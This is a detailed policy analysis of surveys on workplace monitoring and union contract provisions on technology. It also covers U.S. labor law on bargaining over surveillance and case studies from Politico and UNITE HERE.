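In the brief's charts for single provisions, notice, explanation and the right to correct data are associated with both members' understanding of the technology and their input into it. The right to dispute decisions is associated only with understanding, and access to data only with input. Limits on data collection are associated with neither.

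Notice and explanation give members information, so their link with understanding is expected if they work. The result for limits is also reasonable, because a provision can protect workers very well without raising either score. If a contract keeps cameras out of the cab, for example, the driver has no camera to understand and may see the ban as the union's achievement rather than as personal input.

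Other parts are harder to explain. Seeing their own data should help workers understand a tracking system at least as much as having the right to correct those data, which is hard to do without seeing them. About a quarter of the members who reported the right to correct data had also ticked every other provision. If some of them simply ticked and agreed with everything, their answers would make the right to correct data look more important than it is.

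Hertel-Fernandez does not say whether he tested the provisions one at a time or all together. Members often reported several provisions, so if he tested each one alone, its result would include some of the others' association with the outcome. If he tested them together, their associations would be difficult to separate, and small changes in the data could move a provision from "related" to "not related". The ranking in the charts is therefore not a reliable guide for a union choosing what to bargain for.

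### Do provisions cause the difference?

Hertel-Fernandez concludes that collective bargaining "can be effective at increasing workers' knowledge and control" over the tools. This is plausible, and he cites research on call centers in which specific clauses did change working conditions. But the survey's design cannot show what effects the provisions have, and its results have several other possible explanations.

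Some members are more involved in their union than others. A shop steward is more likely than a new hire to have read the contract, to know how the scanners work and to sit on a committee that discusses new software. Stewards would score high on all three questions even if the contract's provisions had no effect on anyone's understanding or input. Controlling for members' backgrounds, sectors and unions reduces the differences by a little more than a quarter, but none of the controls measures how active a member is in the union.

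Experience may also shape what members believe about their contracts. Suppose a manager emails staff before installing new cameras and asks for comments, purely as good practice. An employee who remembers the email may assume the contract required it and report a notice provision. The same employee would also correctly report understanding the technology and having input. In this case, being consulted leads the employee to report a provision that the contract may not contain.

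An employer that consults its workers is also more likely to agree to a notice clause, because the clause only requires what the employer already does. If a hospital that has always asked nurses to test new software signs one, its nurses would report having both a provision and input on technology, but they would have had the same input without the clause.

How closely employers track their workers could also affect the results. A driver with a camera in the cab learns how tracking affects the job, and the driver's union has a reason to bargain over the camera. Provisions and understanding would then be correlated even if the provisions did not improve understanding. Tracking is a weaker explanation for a link between provisions and input. Gallup found that 61 percent of employees whose work was monitored "a lot" had less influence over new technology than they thought they should have, compared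 with 45 percent of those who were not monitored. Heavy monitoring might therefore hide part of that link.

Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, a habit known as acquiescence. The favorable answers were to agree with both statements and to tick a box on the question about provisions, so a member with this habit would appear to be protected, well informed and influential. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes a survey on political beliefs in which inattentive and fraudulent respondents created a spurious relationship. Attention checks alone did not fully solve the problem.

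Habitual yes-sayers could produce roughly a third of the published 1.03-point difference. This estimate assumes that 7 percent of the union sample, their share in Mercer's survey, ticked a provision and strongly agreed that they had input. It also assumes that everyone else averaged 3 points whether or not they reported a provision. The difference would then be about 0.37 points.

Indiscriminate agreement could produce the whole difference only if about 20 percent of the sample, or half of all members who reported a provision, answered this way. That is hard to believe when "strongly disagree" was the most common answer on input. Indiscriminate agreement should also link all six provisions to both outcomes, but the results differ by provision. It probably inflates the results without accounting for all of them.

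Several explanations could each account for part of the difference. If agreeable respondents produced a third of it and members' involvement in their unions another third, the effect of the provisions would be much smaller than the regressions suggest. The regressions could also understate the effect, because members who know their rights may expect more say and be harder to satisfy, which would lower their scores on input.

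### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would survey the same members before and after their contracts came up for renewal. Researchers would read both versions of each contract and compare members who gained a provision with those who did not. Some of these comparisons should be between workplaces of the same employer. If a hospital chain agrees to a notice clause at only one of two hospitals, and members' input rises only there, the chain's general willingness to consult staff cannot easily explain the difference.

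Members who are active in their union or inclined to agree with survey statements would score high in both survey rounds, so those traits would have little effect on the measured change. If the provisions matter, understanding or input should rise after the new contract takes effect, including among members who can't name the clause. If the employer already consulted its workers, input should be high before the contract and stay about the same.

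The questionnaire would need several additions:

- questions on whether the employer tracks the respondent, and with which tools
- factual questions about those tools, such as whether the scanner records breaks, with answers that researchers could check with the employer
- a reversed statement, such as "Managers choose the technology I use without asking me", so that a respondent who agrees with everything contradicts the answer on input
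- a statement on an unrelated part of the contract, such as how the pension works.

The pension statement would help reveal other causes. If members' understanding of their pensions also appeared to improve after they gained a camera clause, the cause would probably be something broader, such as a lively contract campaign.

Large surveys already follow the same workers over time. According to Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), more than 11,000 people took part in both 2025 and 2026. But if one in ten belonged to a union, a third of those had a contract renewed between the two rounds, and a tenth of the renewals added a provision, only about 37 people would have gained one. Researchers would therefore have to recruit members through unions that were about to negotiate.

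A cheaper experiment could test the effect of knowing about a provision. A union whose contract already contains one could send a one-page explanation to a random half of its members and survey everyone a few months later. Random assignment would keep the two halves from differing systematically in how active or agreeable they were. Comparing their answers could show whether the explanation improved members' understanding of the tools and whether it also gave them more say over them. The experiment could not show what the provision does for members who never hear of it, so it would complement the before-and-after study, not replace it.

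## Where monitoring is common and where contracts cover it

A ban on cab cameras matters most to drivers whose employer would otherwise install them. To judge whether contracts protect the right people, researchers need to know which workers their employers track and what the contracts say about tracking tools. The union survey did not measure whether employers track workers, so Hertel-Fernandez relies mainly on three other surveys, whose headline U.S. figures are 69, 42 and 90 percent.

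### What workers report

The 69 percent comes from his own July 2024 survey, for which YouGov interviewed 1,273 employed adults from its online panel. The margin of error is 3.3 percentage points. For each of four kinds of monitoring, he counted workers who said it happened all or some of the time. According to Equitable Growth's report on the survey, 52 percent said their employer monitored their use of computers, phones or tablets, 45 percent reported cameras, 37 percent productivity tracking and 27 percent location tracking. Thirty-four percent said that software set their schedules, 32 percent said that it assigned their tasks, and 40 percent reported at least one of the two.

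The 52 percent figure for device monitoring covers only workers who regularly use such devices on the job, or 83 percent of the total. Among all workers, the share is about 43 percent, so device monitoring is roughly as common as cameras. In the 2026 brief, Hertel-Fernandez calls device monitoring the most common form without mentioning this qualification.

The camera question asked about video cameras that monitor "your work or workplace", so a cashier filmed by a camera meant for shoplifters could also correctly say yes. The 37 percent figure for productivity tracking is a better guide to how many people, like the warehouse picker, work with a device that times them.

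The second survey, the American Job Quality Study, is much larger. Jobs for the Future (2025) led it with Gallup and two other organizations. In January and February 2025, it surveyed 18,429 adults who had worked for pay in the previous week, including gig and informal workers as well as conventional employees. Among employees, 12 percent reported "a lot" of technological monitoring of their work performance, 14 percent "some", 16 percent "a little" and 40 percent none. Seventeen percent were not sure.

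The first three groups make up the 42 percent, which is close to the 37 percent in the 2024 survey only if workers who answered "a little" are counted. Those workers might not have said "some of the time" in 2024, and without them the larger survey's figure falls to 26 percent. The agreement between the two surveys is therefore weaker evidence that YouGov's panel gives accurate answers than it first appears.

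The study's second round took place in early 2026. Gallup's summary of it covers workers' own use of AI but gives no new figure for monitoring. The Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality* also covers workers' own use, reporting that one in four had used generative AI in their job in the previous month.

### Work speed, anxiety and injuries

The 2024 survey is also the main source for the claim that monitoring harms workers. Among workers whose employer tracked their productivity all the time, 46 percent said they had to work faster than is safe or healthy, compared with 15 percent of those whose employer never tracked it. In the first group, 53 percent said they felt anxious at work, compared with 41 percent in the second. About 9 percent of the first group and 4 percent of the second had been injured at work in the past year.

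The difference in work speed is far too large to be due to chance. The injury figures are less certain because they come from few people. About 470 respondents reported productivity tracking all or some of the time. If half of them said "all the time", the 9 percent injured in that group would be about 21 workers, and the margin of error would be more than 4 points (our calculation).

After Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for occupation, industry, employer size, union presence and workers' own characteristics, the injury rates were still 9.6 and 5.2 percent. The gap therefore can't be explained by, for example, warehouses having both more scanners and more injuries than offices. But it could still reflect differences between warehouses. A company that promises same-day delivery may both install scanners and demand a punishing pace, and that pace could cause injuries with or without the scanners.

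Research inside warehouses suggests one way tracking itself could add pressure. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), Cheon and Erickson interviewed 16 Amazon warehouse workers and observed workers' online communities over two years. They describe mismatches between the work the system recorded and the work people did, which someone then had to sort out. When a system misses part of the work, workers have a reason to rush through the part it counts.

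Among workers who strongly agreed that their employer used monitoring to discipline people, 57 percent said they worked too fast, compared with 14 percent of those who strongly disagreed. Believing that monitoring was for safety or to improve performance had no such link. Workers who feel rushed may think worse of their employer's motives. But if the purpose of monitoring matters as much as these answers suggest, a clause that bars employers from using tracking data for discipline should protect health better than a clause that only requires notice. The union survey had no option for a clause barring disciplinary use.

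### Why managers report more than workers

The 90 percent figure comes from employers. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries and published the full results in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* in February 2025. A later summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces*, lists the 15 tools the survey asked about, including software that allocates shifts, records working time, tracks location, analyzes the tone of calls, sets targets and sanctions poor performance. A firm with any one of these tools counts as a user. By that measure, 90 percent of firms in the United States were users, compared with an average of 79 percent in the four European countries and 40 percent in Japan.

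Managers report monitoring more often than workers do partly because a manager answers yes if the company tracks any of its employees. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees tracks only its 200 drivers. Its manager would answer yes, but only 200 of the employees would. Even if everyone answered truthfully, 100 percent of managers at such companies would report monitoring, compared with 20 percent of workers.

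The surveys of managers and workers also draw on different mixes of firms. A café with eight employees has no middle managers to interview, but its staff can appear in a survey of workers. In the 2024 survey, 43 percent of people at organizations with fewer than 10 workers reported monitoring, compared with 88 percent at organizations with 1,000 or more. The latter figure is close to the American managers' 90 percent, although the questions differed.

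The OECD attributes its high rates of algorithmic management to its broad definition. This explanation is convincing for Japan, where most firms with any algorithmic management use only one type of tool, but less so for the United States, where more than three-quarters of managers said their firm had at least 10 of the 15 tools. A much stricter definition would still include most American firms, unless some managers ticked tools without checking whether their firm had them.

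Some workers also don't know what their employer collects. Office workers may never learn that a program logs which applications they open, because such software is harder to notice than an Amazon picker's scanner. In the American Job Quality Study, 17 percent of employees were unsure whether their employer monitored them. If employers monitored all of them, the share of employees under monitoring would be 59 percent instead of 42. Some workers may also wrongly assume that their employer tracks them, which would make the true share lower.

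### Do contracts cover the most monitored sectors?

Hertel-Fernandez concludes that union members do not report the most contract provisions in the sectors where workers report the most exposure to monitoring. Across nine industries, he finds "if anything, a negative relationship" between the two, which would mean that union protections are more common where workers need them less.

This section compares exposure to monitoring in the 2024 survey with contract provisions in the 2025 survey. It covers the seven sectors for which the text of the two publications gives enough information.

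| Sector | Monitoring, all workers (2024) | Provisions, union members (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Above average | Among the highest |
| Retail | Above average | Among the lowest |
| Manufacturing | Above average | Among the lowest |
| Transportation | Above average | Described both ways |
| Health care | Above average | Described both ways |
| Construction | Below average | Among the highest |
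| Education | Below average | Among the lowest |

Retail, manufacturing and construction fit the claim of a mismatch, while information and education contradict it. The brief is inconsistent about the other two sectors, transportation and health care. Its key takeaways list transportation among the sectors where provisions are most common, and it recommends that other unions learn from transportation and health care. But two paragraphs later, it gives transportation as an example of a sector with high exposure that is not among those with more coverage. An earlier passage treats health care in much the same way. Four of the seven sectors contradict the mismatch if both have high coverage, but five support it if neither does.

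Nine industries are also too few to establish a weak relationship in either direction. If the correlation between exposure to monitoring and contract provisions were −0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.76 to +0.54 (our calculation). That range includes both a strong mismatch and a fairly good match.

Small samples within each industry make the problem worse, and they already make the union survey's results by sector less reliable. The 2024 survey would have had fewer than 100 respondents per industry on average. Random error tends to hide real relationships. If half the variation between industries in each survey were noise, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3 on average.

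The exposure figures describe all workers in a sector, most of whom do not belong to a union, while the figures for provisions describe only union members. Comparing the two could mislead even if both samples were perfect. For example, a sector might have 90 non-union delivery drivers, 72 of whom have cameras in their vans, and 10 union mechanics who are not monitored and have no contract provision on monitoring. Exposure in the sector would be 72 percent and no union member would have a provision, which would look like a failure of bargaining even though no union member was exposed without protection.

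Retail is the most plausible case of a real gap between monitoring and contract protection. Its workers report above-average monitoring, and only 22 percent of members of the main grocery union reported a provision. But some of that monitoring may come from security cameras, and a union has less reason to bargain over a camera that points at the door. Contract coverage may well not closely follow exposure to monitoring, but the brief's evidence cannot show that coverage is lower where monitoring is more common. Hertel-Fernandez also uses the mismatch to argue for legislation alongside bargaining, though the small share of workers who have a union supports that argument better.

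### Are union workers monitored more, or told more?

A different comparison seems to show the opposite. In the 2024 survey, 85 percent of unionized workers reported monitoring, compared with 64 percent of other workers. Unionized workers were also 82 percent more likely to report automated assignment of schedules and tasks. By our calculation, that corresponds to roughly 61 percent of unionized workers and 34 percent of others, if the figure counts workers who reported automated assignment of either schedules or tasks.

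The rates of 85 percent for unionized workers and 64 percent for others average out to the overall 68.5 percent only if about 21 percent of respondents were unionized. Nationally, unions represent about 11 percent of wage and salary workers. Hertel-Fernandez may have counted everyone whose workplace has a union, including managers and others outside the bargaining unit. Some respondents may also have falsely reported having a union.

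False claims could account for much of the difference between unionized and nonunion workers in reported automated assignment. In an extreme case, 7 percent of the sample would be bogus respondents who said yes to everything, including the question about a union. Without them, the share of unionized workers reporting monitoring would fall from 85 to about 78 percent, and two-thirds of the difference from nonunion workers would remain. The share reporting automated assignment would fall from 61 to about 42 percent, and the difference would shrink from 27 points to 8 or 9.

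Unionized workers may well actually be monitored more, because many of them work for government and large employers, where reported monitoring was above average. Suppose half of unionized workers and a quarter of other workers are at organizations with at least 1,000 people, where 88 percent report monitoring, and that 60 percent of workers everywhere else report it. Then 74 percent of unionized workers and 67 percent of the others would report monitoring, even if unions had no effect. That 7-point gap is a third of the difference the survey found. The published comparison does not adjust for employer size or industry.

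A union contract might encourage monitoring. An employer that has to prove misconduct to an arbitrator has more use for a time-stamped log than one that can fire people at will. Contract rules can also make automation easier. If overtime must go to the most senior available worker, software can apply the rule faster than a supervisor and with fewer grievances. That might help explain why the difference is larger for automated assignment than for monitoring.

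The other possibility is that unionized workers know more about monitoring that happens everywhere. Sixty-five percent of them said their employer used it to protect health and safety, compared with 37 percent of nonunion workers. This could mean that unions explain the tools to their members, or that unions have persuaded employers to use the tools differently.

The provisions that members report are probably too rare to account for the whole difference. Suppose employers monitor 90 percent of both groups, which would mean that 71 percent of monitored non-union workers know about it. If every monitored union member who reports a notice clause knew about the monitoring, and other members were no better informed than non-union workers, 70 percent of unionized workers would report monitoring. If every monitored member who reports any of the six provisions knew about it, the figure would be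 74 percent, still well short of the 85 percent who reported it. Stewards and newsletters could inform other members, but they would have to reach a large share of them to explain the rest.

Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan found unmet demand for influence over technology among workers with union representation. Either heavier monitoring or higher expectations could produce it, so the finding fits both accounts.

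Hertel-Fernandez's existing survey answers could help show whether unionized workers report more monitoring because they face more of it or because they are better informed about it. If they are mainly better informed, the gap between their reports and other workers' should be largest for hidden monitoring, such as software that reads messages, and smallest for visible monitoring, such as ceiling cameras. If they face more monitoring, the gap should also appear for cameras. The "not sure" option in the American Job Quality Study offers another check, because better-informed workers should choose it less often.

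### Data that would settle the question

Surveying managers and workers at the same workplaces would show whether unionized workers are monitored more or are just more aware of monitoring. Managers would list the tools in use and the jobs they cover, and workers would say which tools they knew about. If managers reported monitoring 90 percent of unionized workers and 70 percent of the rest, unionized workers would face more monitoring. If managers gave the same figure for both groups but the workers' own reports still differed, the groups would differ only in awareness. Researchers would also need to compare employers of similar size in the same industry.

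No federal survey collects comparable data. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech 2026) describes two Census Bureau surveys that ask businesses about AI. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI and whether they plan to, and allows only yes or no answers. The Annual Business Survey has more detailed questions, but they change from one round to the next. A yes in either survey could refer to a chatbot that drafts advertisements rather than software that monitors or manages workers.

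Researchers also cannot connect these answers to what happens to workers. Beech points out that the Census Bureau has not linked either business survey to its Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics program, which uses wage records to follow people from one employer to the next. Even if they were linked, the data would show a worker's industry but not their occupation, so researchers could not tell a warehouse's pickers from its accountants.

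Equitable Growth's 2024 report proposed adding questions for workers to the Current Population Survey and questions for managers to the Annual Business Survey, each as a supplement. The Current Population Survey already records union membership, and its supplement would provide far larger samples by industry and union status, enough to test the sector mismatch properly. But workers can report only the monitoring they have noticed, so distinguishing how much they are monitored from how much they notice would also require managers' answers, preferably from the same workplaces.

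Current federal efforts to measure AI's effects on work focus on jobs and wages rather than monitoring. Congress attached a directive to the 2026 federal budget calling on the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects, "including job loss, creation, and displacement", and nine senators followed up with a letter in the spring, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026). In June, three senators introduced a bill to improve federal measurement of AI's impact on the workforce, *To authorize certain labor market data collection activities* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Labor Department plans a research hub on AI adoption, displaced jobs and wages. A count of lost jobs would not include a picker who keeps the job but now works under software that times every pause.

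The Labor Department is also turning to companies for data, partly because response rates to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' surveys have plummeted, and has signed memorandums of understanding with many technology firms (Axios, *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*, 2026). Vendors' records could help measure workers' exposure to monitoring by showing which employers bought a monitoring product, but only workers can report whether anyone told them about it.

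## How provisions are bargained for and enforced

Federal labor law requires most private employers to tell a union before they start monitoring the workers it represents, even if the contract has no clause on monitoring. A contract can add to this duty, but it can also waive it, sometimes without the union intending it.

### From a new tool to an enforced right

Suppose the grocery warehouse wants to buy software that times the gaps between a picker's scans. It should tell the union while the plan can still change. The union can then ask what the software records, who sees the results and whether the company uses it at other sites. The company must provide the information the union needs to bargain. The two sides might agree on a clause that forbids discipline for any gap shorter than 15 minutes. If they reach a genuine impasse instead, the company may install the software on terms it had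 already offered.

Suppose the union and the employer agreed on the clause, and a supervisor warns a picker over a 12-minute gap. If the union files a grievance and meetings with managers don't settle it, an arbitrator would probably cancel the warning. The arbitrator's power comes from the contract, so the remedy is easier to predict when the clause is precise.

A company that installs the software without telling the union has probably broken the law. If the contract has no clause on the subject, the company has not broken the contract, so the union has to complain to the NLRB instead of an arbitrator. The NLRB explained how the employer's duty depends on the contract in *Endurance Environmental Solutions, LLC* (2024), a ruling about cameras in garbage trucks.

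| The contract … | Before introducing the tool, the employer must … | The union takes a violation to … |
|---|---|---|
| restricts the tool | get the union's consent to change the restriction | usually an arbitrator |
| doesn't address the tool | notify the union and bargain to agreement or impasse | the NLRB |
| lets the employer introduce the tool alone | at most, bargain over its effects on workers | the NLRB, over the effects |

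Employers and unions often disagree about whether a contract lets the employer act alone, because few contracts mention monitoring when they list management's rights.

### When employers must bargain over monitoring

In 1997, in a case against Colgate-Palmolive, the Board ruled that an employer must bargain before it uses hidden cameras. Under the Board's test, an employer must bargain over a matter that is "germane to the working environment" and lies outside the decisions at the core of running a business, such as which products to sell. Michigan LARA (2012), a decision from the state's regulatory department about public employees, recounts this test and notes that the Colgate-Palmolive cameras were in a restroom and a fitness room.

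The Board compared hidden cameras to physical examinations, drug tests and polygraphs, which employers already had to bargain over, according to a 2003 appeals court opinion reproduced by Justia. All of these can produce evidence that gets a worker fired. Privacy law offered workers less protection at the time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Law at Work* (1997) describes the Board's ruling alongside a court decision that open video surveillance of a common work area did not violate workers' right to privacy.

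Employers object that a camera meant to catch a thief is useless once they announce it. National Steel made this argument after it hid a camera in a manager's file cabinet in 1999 to find out who was using the office at night. According to Hall Approved's *Nat'l Steel Corp v. NLRB*, the camera caught an employee making long-distance calls, and the company fired him or her. While pursuing the grievance, the local union's president learned of the Colgate-Palmolive ruling and brought a copy to a meeting with the company.

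The union also asked about other hidden cameras. The company refused to answer, arguing that "disclosing the location of this equipment would defeat its purpose" (Mondaq 2002). The Board ruled that the company had to bargain and look for a compromise on secrecy instead of refusing, and the appeals court upheld the order.

This is a reasonable answer to the security objection, because a union can agree to rules for hidden cameras without knowing where the cameras are. The rules might allow a camera only where the company already suspects theft, and require the company to remove it after 30 days and give the union the footage before any disciplinary hearing.

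The remedy for breaking the duty to bargain can be weak. In June 1998, the brewer Anheuser-Busch hid cameras in an area where employees sometimes worked and took breaks, without telling the union. In one month the cameras caught 16 employees in misconduct such as smoking marijuana and taking long breaks, according to *The Union Workplace Meets Big Brother*, and the company fired, suspended or warned them. In 2005, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit agreed with the National Labor Relations Board that the company should have bargained, but found that the Board had poorly justified its refusal to order compensation for the workers. The Board reconsidered and refused again in 2007, because the company had disciplined the workers for real misconduct.

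The union won its legal case nine years after the cameras went in, but the discipline stood. A contract clause that excluded evidence from unannounced cameras would have given an arbitrator grounds to overturn the discipline.

The Colgate-Palmolive ruling left open whether employers must also bargain over visible cameras, as the law firm McNees points out in *More on Workplace Surveillance* (2022). Later cases have applied the duty to visible cameras. In September 2025, a Board judge ruled against a gas pipeline installer that had put cameras in company vehicles without negotiating and had punished workers for covering the lenses, according to Campbell's *NLRB Judge Dings Pipeline Co. For Forcing Cams On Workers* (2025).

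All of these cases concern cameras, so the duty to bargain is better established for surveillance than for automated management. Software that scores workers for discipline should easily meet the same test. Software that decides which aisle a picker works in is less certain to, because an employer would argue that assigning work is part of running the business, while a union would answer that workload is a working condition. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, advises them in *How AI Will Fundamentally Reshape Work in Labor Relations* (2026) to check whether a use of AI triggers a duty to bargain.

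### When a contract gives up the right to bargain

In August 2020, Endurance Environmental Solutions, which hauls trash to landfills, decided to put cameras in all 400 of its trucks, including the five or six at a site in Florence, Kentucky, where the Teamsters represented the drivers. Each camera has one lens facing the road and one facing the driver. It records continuously but permanently keeps only the 10 seconds before and 5 seconds after an event such as a collision, hard braking or speeding. An outside firm reviews each clip for behavior such as texting or falling asleep and scores the event. Endurance then decides whether to coach or discipline the driver.

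The union learned of the plan from a steward in January 2021 and demanded to bargain. Endurance answered that it did not have to bargain. Its safety manager later testified that the company relied on the management-rights clause in the contract, which allowed it to "implement changes in equipment".

Whether those words were enough depends on how clearly a union must give up its right to bargain. Under the Board's 2019 ruling in MV Transportation, an employer may act alone if its action falls within a clause that lets it do so, even if the clause doesn't mention that action. The judge who first heard the Endurance case applied this "contract coverage" test in 2022. The judge reasoned that trucks are equipment and cameras change them, so the company had no duty to bargain over the cameras or even over their effects on drivers.

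In December 2024, nearly four years after the union's demand, the Board used the case to overrule MV Transportation. It restored an older test, under which a union gives up the right only if the contract does so in "clear and unmistakable" terms. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the contract did not mention cameras, and nothing in the record suggested the two sides had considered them in negotiations. LCW's *NLRB Makes It More Difficult for Employers to Make Unilateral Changes* reports that the Board ordered the company to bargain on request over both the decision and its effects, and to post notices of employees' rights.

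Applying the stricter test, the judge had sided with Endurance on the cameras but still found that the company broke the law by not telling the union whether other sites used cameras, and under what policies. Endurance did not contest that finding. A right to information is therefore useful even when a contract lets the employer install whatever it likes.

#### The arguments over waiver

Employers see contract coverage as holding both sides to what they signed. A company may have agreed to higher wages in exchange for broad management rights, and in employers' view it should not have to pay again each time it uses those rights. *Board Adopts Contract Coverage Standard*, the NLRB's summary of the 2019 ruling, adds that the test encourages both sides to anticipate problems and settle them in the contract.

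Lauren McFerran, who dissented in 2019 and chaired the Board in 2024, replied that the test gives employers a "powerful incentive" to insist on sweeping clauses, according to FreightWaves' *Federal labor board ruling seen as win for LTL employers*. In the Endurance case, the Board's general counsel, who acts as its prosecutor, argued that a clause on new processes, equipment and job content could cover almost any change, leaving the union with little to bargain over until the contract expired.

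The unions have the better argument when a tool is new. A union that accepts "changes in equipment" is probably thinking of trucks and compactors, not of an outside firm scoring its drivers. But cameras were not new to trucking when Endurance and the Teamsters signed their contract in 2018. The Teamsters' national freight agreement had a section on cameras in 1994, so the union could have asked for a similar section at Endurance.

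The company's other argument was safety. In March 2021, its safety manager sent the union a letter with a crossed-out but legible line that read "bargaining at the expense of safety cannot be a starting point". The argument has some merit, because a camera that catches a driver falling asleep may prevent a death, and bargaining delays its use.

But bargaining can be quick. When the union and the company began negotiating their next contract in September 2021, the union proposed terms for the cameras, and the two sides tentatively agreed on their permitted uses in less than eight weeks. A pandemic shortage of cameras delayed installation in the Florence trucks by more than a year, so the company seems never to have installed cameras in those trucks before bargaining over them. The Board's dissenting member, Marvin Kaplan, therefore had a fair objection to the ruling.

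How much a notice clause adds also depends on which test applies. Under the Endurance test, a union whose contract doesn't address monitoring can still insist on notice and bargaining, so a clause mainly adds a faster way to enforce that right. Some members who correctly told Hertel-Fernandez that their contract had no provision would therefore still have a union with a legal right to notice.

Under contract coverage, a union facing a broad management-rights clause may have only the protections found elsewhere in the contract. A clause that requires only notice could even hurt the union, because an employer could argue that a duty to announce new tools implies a right to introduce them afterward without bargaining. A careful negotiator would add a sentence stating that the union gives up no rights by accepting notice.

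### The law in late 2026

The Colgate-Palmolive ruling still stands. Endurance appears to stand as well, but probably not for long. Carey (2026), the Board's current general counsel, wrote in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, a memo of 26 August 2026, that the Board should overturn Endurance and return to MV Transportation. Until the Board does so, its regional offices must apply existing law. The memo lists more than a dozen precedents that Carey wants to change, but not Colgate-Palmolive.

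By custom, the Board overturns a precedent only if three members vote to do so, according to Brightmine's *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions* (2026). Republicans gained a third seat when James Macy joined the Board on 17 August. The new majority reversed its first precedent in September, but that case concerned discipline for outbursts on picket lines and in similar settings, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

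Endurance was also less secure from the start than it looked. The company appealed to the D.C. Circuit, where the Board defended the ruling in June 2025, according to Law360's *Endurance Environmental Solutions, LLC v. NLRB*. Any employer may appeal a Board order to that court, which has applied contract coverage for decades. In 2016, the court ordered the Board to pay an employer's legal costs because the Board kept arguing for the older test. An employer that has a broad management-rights clause and can afford an appeal may therefore escape the duty to bargain whatever the Board decides.

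Carey also wants to overturn two 2023 rulings that make it harder for employers to justify a change by citing similar past changes. According to the memo, the rulings "make for slower labor contracts" by requiring bargaining over every issue. If the Board agrees, a warehouse that has updated its tracking software every spring for ten years could argue that it does not have to bargain over the next update. Unions could reply that the updates are not all similar, since one may fix an error and another may add timing of bathroom breaks.

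### Government employees

The NLRB has no authority over government employers. State law ranges from broad bargaining rights to North Carolina's ban on public-sector union contracts. Where states do require bargaining, their labor agencies often draw on private-sector labor law. The decision in the Michigan case, which concerned additional surveillance cameras, analyzed the NLRB's rulings on hidden cameras even though they did not bind the state.

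Federal agencies have more freedom than private companies because the 1978 law on federal bargaining lets them choose whether to bargain over the technology they use to do their work. They normally still have to bargain over the procedures for using that technology and over arrangements for employees it harms. A union might therefore not be able to stop an agency from buying tracking software, but it could demand rules on how supervisors use the results. Contract coverage began in federal-sector law before courts applied it to private employers.

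President Trump's order of March 2025 removed even these rights for most of the federal workforce. The 1978 law lets a president exclude agencies whose primary work is intelligence, investigation or national security, and the order applied that exception to large parts of the government. An excluded agency has no duty under that law to bargain over monitoring. If it has also canceled its contract, the union may be unable to enforce an existing clause through arbitration.

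### A notice clause and a standard at Politico

Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News approved their first union contract in 2024. The contract requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

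The dispute concerned two products. Live Summaries published AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice presidential debate on Politico's homepage. Capitol AI Report-Builder wrote paying subscribers 500-word policy reports that cited journalists' articles. According to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), no editor checked either product's output, and both made factual errors.

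The union filed its first grievances in August 2024. After talks with management failed, the union went to arbitration. On 26 November 2025, the arbitrator ruled that Politico had violated the contract's requirements on notice, bargaining and human oversight. The arbitrator wrote that AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output" when judged by accuracy and accountability. Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief said they respected the decision, according to Press Gazette.

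The two sides, not the arbitrator, settled the final remedy after several months of negotiation. The NewsGuild announced the result in May 2026 in *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. Twenty-one months after the first grievances, Politico agreed to close the report builder and not to bring back the summaries.

If Politico had broken only the clause's notice requirement, it could have offered to give notice, bargain for 60 days and relaunch the same products. The human oversight requirement was harder to satisfy, because a tool that publishes unedited text violates it no matter how much notice the company gives. A union that wants to stop a particular use of technology needs a standard of this kind, and the notice period gives the union time to check whether the tool meets it.

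Employers can reasonably object to long notice periods, because a company that must wait 60 days for each AI tool may fall behind competitors that release new features every week. At Politico, this objection is weak for the convention, whose dates had been public for more than a year, but stronger for an urgent fix to a product already in use. The words "materially affect" are meant to exempt small changes, but they create disputes over which changes are small. An employer could argue that a report builder for subscribers doesn't change any journalist's duties.

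Although the dispute was not about tracking workers, a union would enforce a monitoring clause in much the same way. It would show that the employer used a tool without the notice or human review the contract required, and ask the arbitrator for a remedy.

### Bargaining over each new tool in hotels

UNITE HERE, a union of almost 300,000 hotel, casino and food-service workers, sought a process for handling new technology rather than a list of restrictions. Its campaign followed problems with an app that told Marriott housekeepers which room to clean next. Fortune reported that the app sent them back and forth between floors and past nearby messy rooms, and that they feared discipline for finishing late. Marriott workers in eight cities went on strike in 2018, partly over such technology. The resulting contract requires 165 days' notice of new technology, and the workers won a process for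 bargaining over it while the contract is in force.

The union has since spread such language to most of its members. It covered over half of them in 2023 (Schwalb 2023, *Written Statement of UNITE HERE*) and over two-thirds in 2025 (Aramayo 2025, *Written Statement of UNITE HERE*), which would be roughly 200,000 people. Aramayo, who leads the union's local in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, also told the Senate that the language had led to around 100 agreements on particular technologies, covering hundreds of worksites. Some locals had to strike or threaten to strike to get the language.

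To prepare for bargaining over housekeeping software, the union asked more than 100 housekeepers to record their assignments. In one case, the program gave a housekeeper 11 rooms on two floors, in an order that required her to switch floors four times and wings another three times while pushing a cart that weighs several hundred pounds. In other cases, it put the rooms of departing guests at the start of the shift. Those rooms need a full linen change and a deep clean, and housekeepers who set their own order usually alternate them with lighter ones.

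The union then negotiated agreements that let housekeepers ignore the order the software recommends. None of the survey's six provisions describes this protection well. It neither limits the data nor creates a right to dispute a decision afterward, because the housekeeper makes the decision herself.

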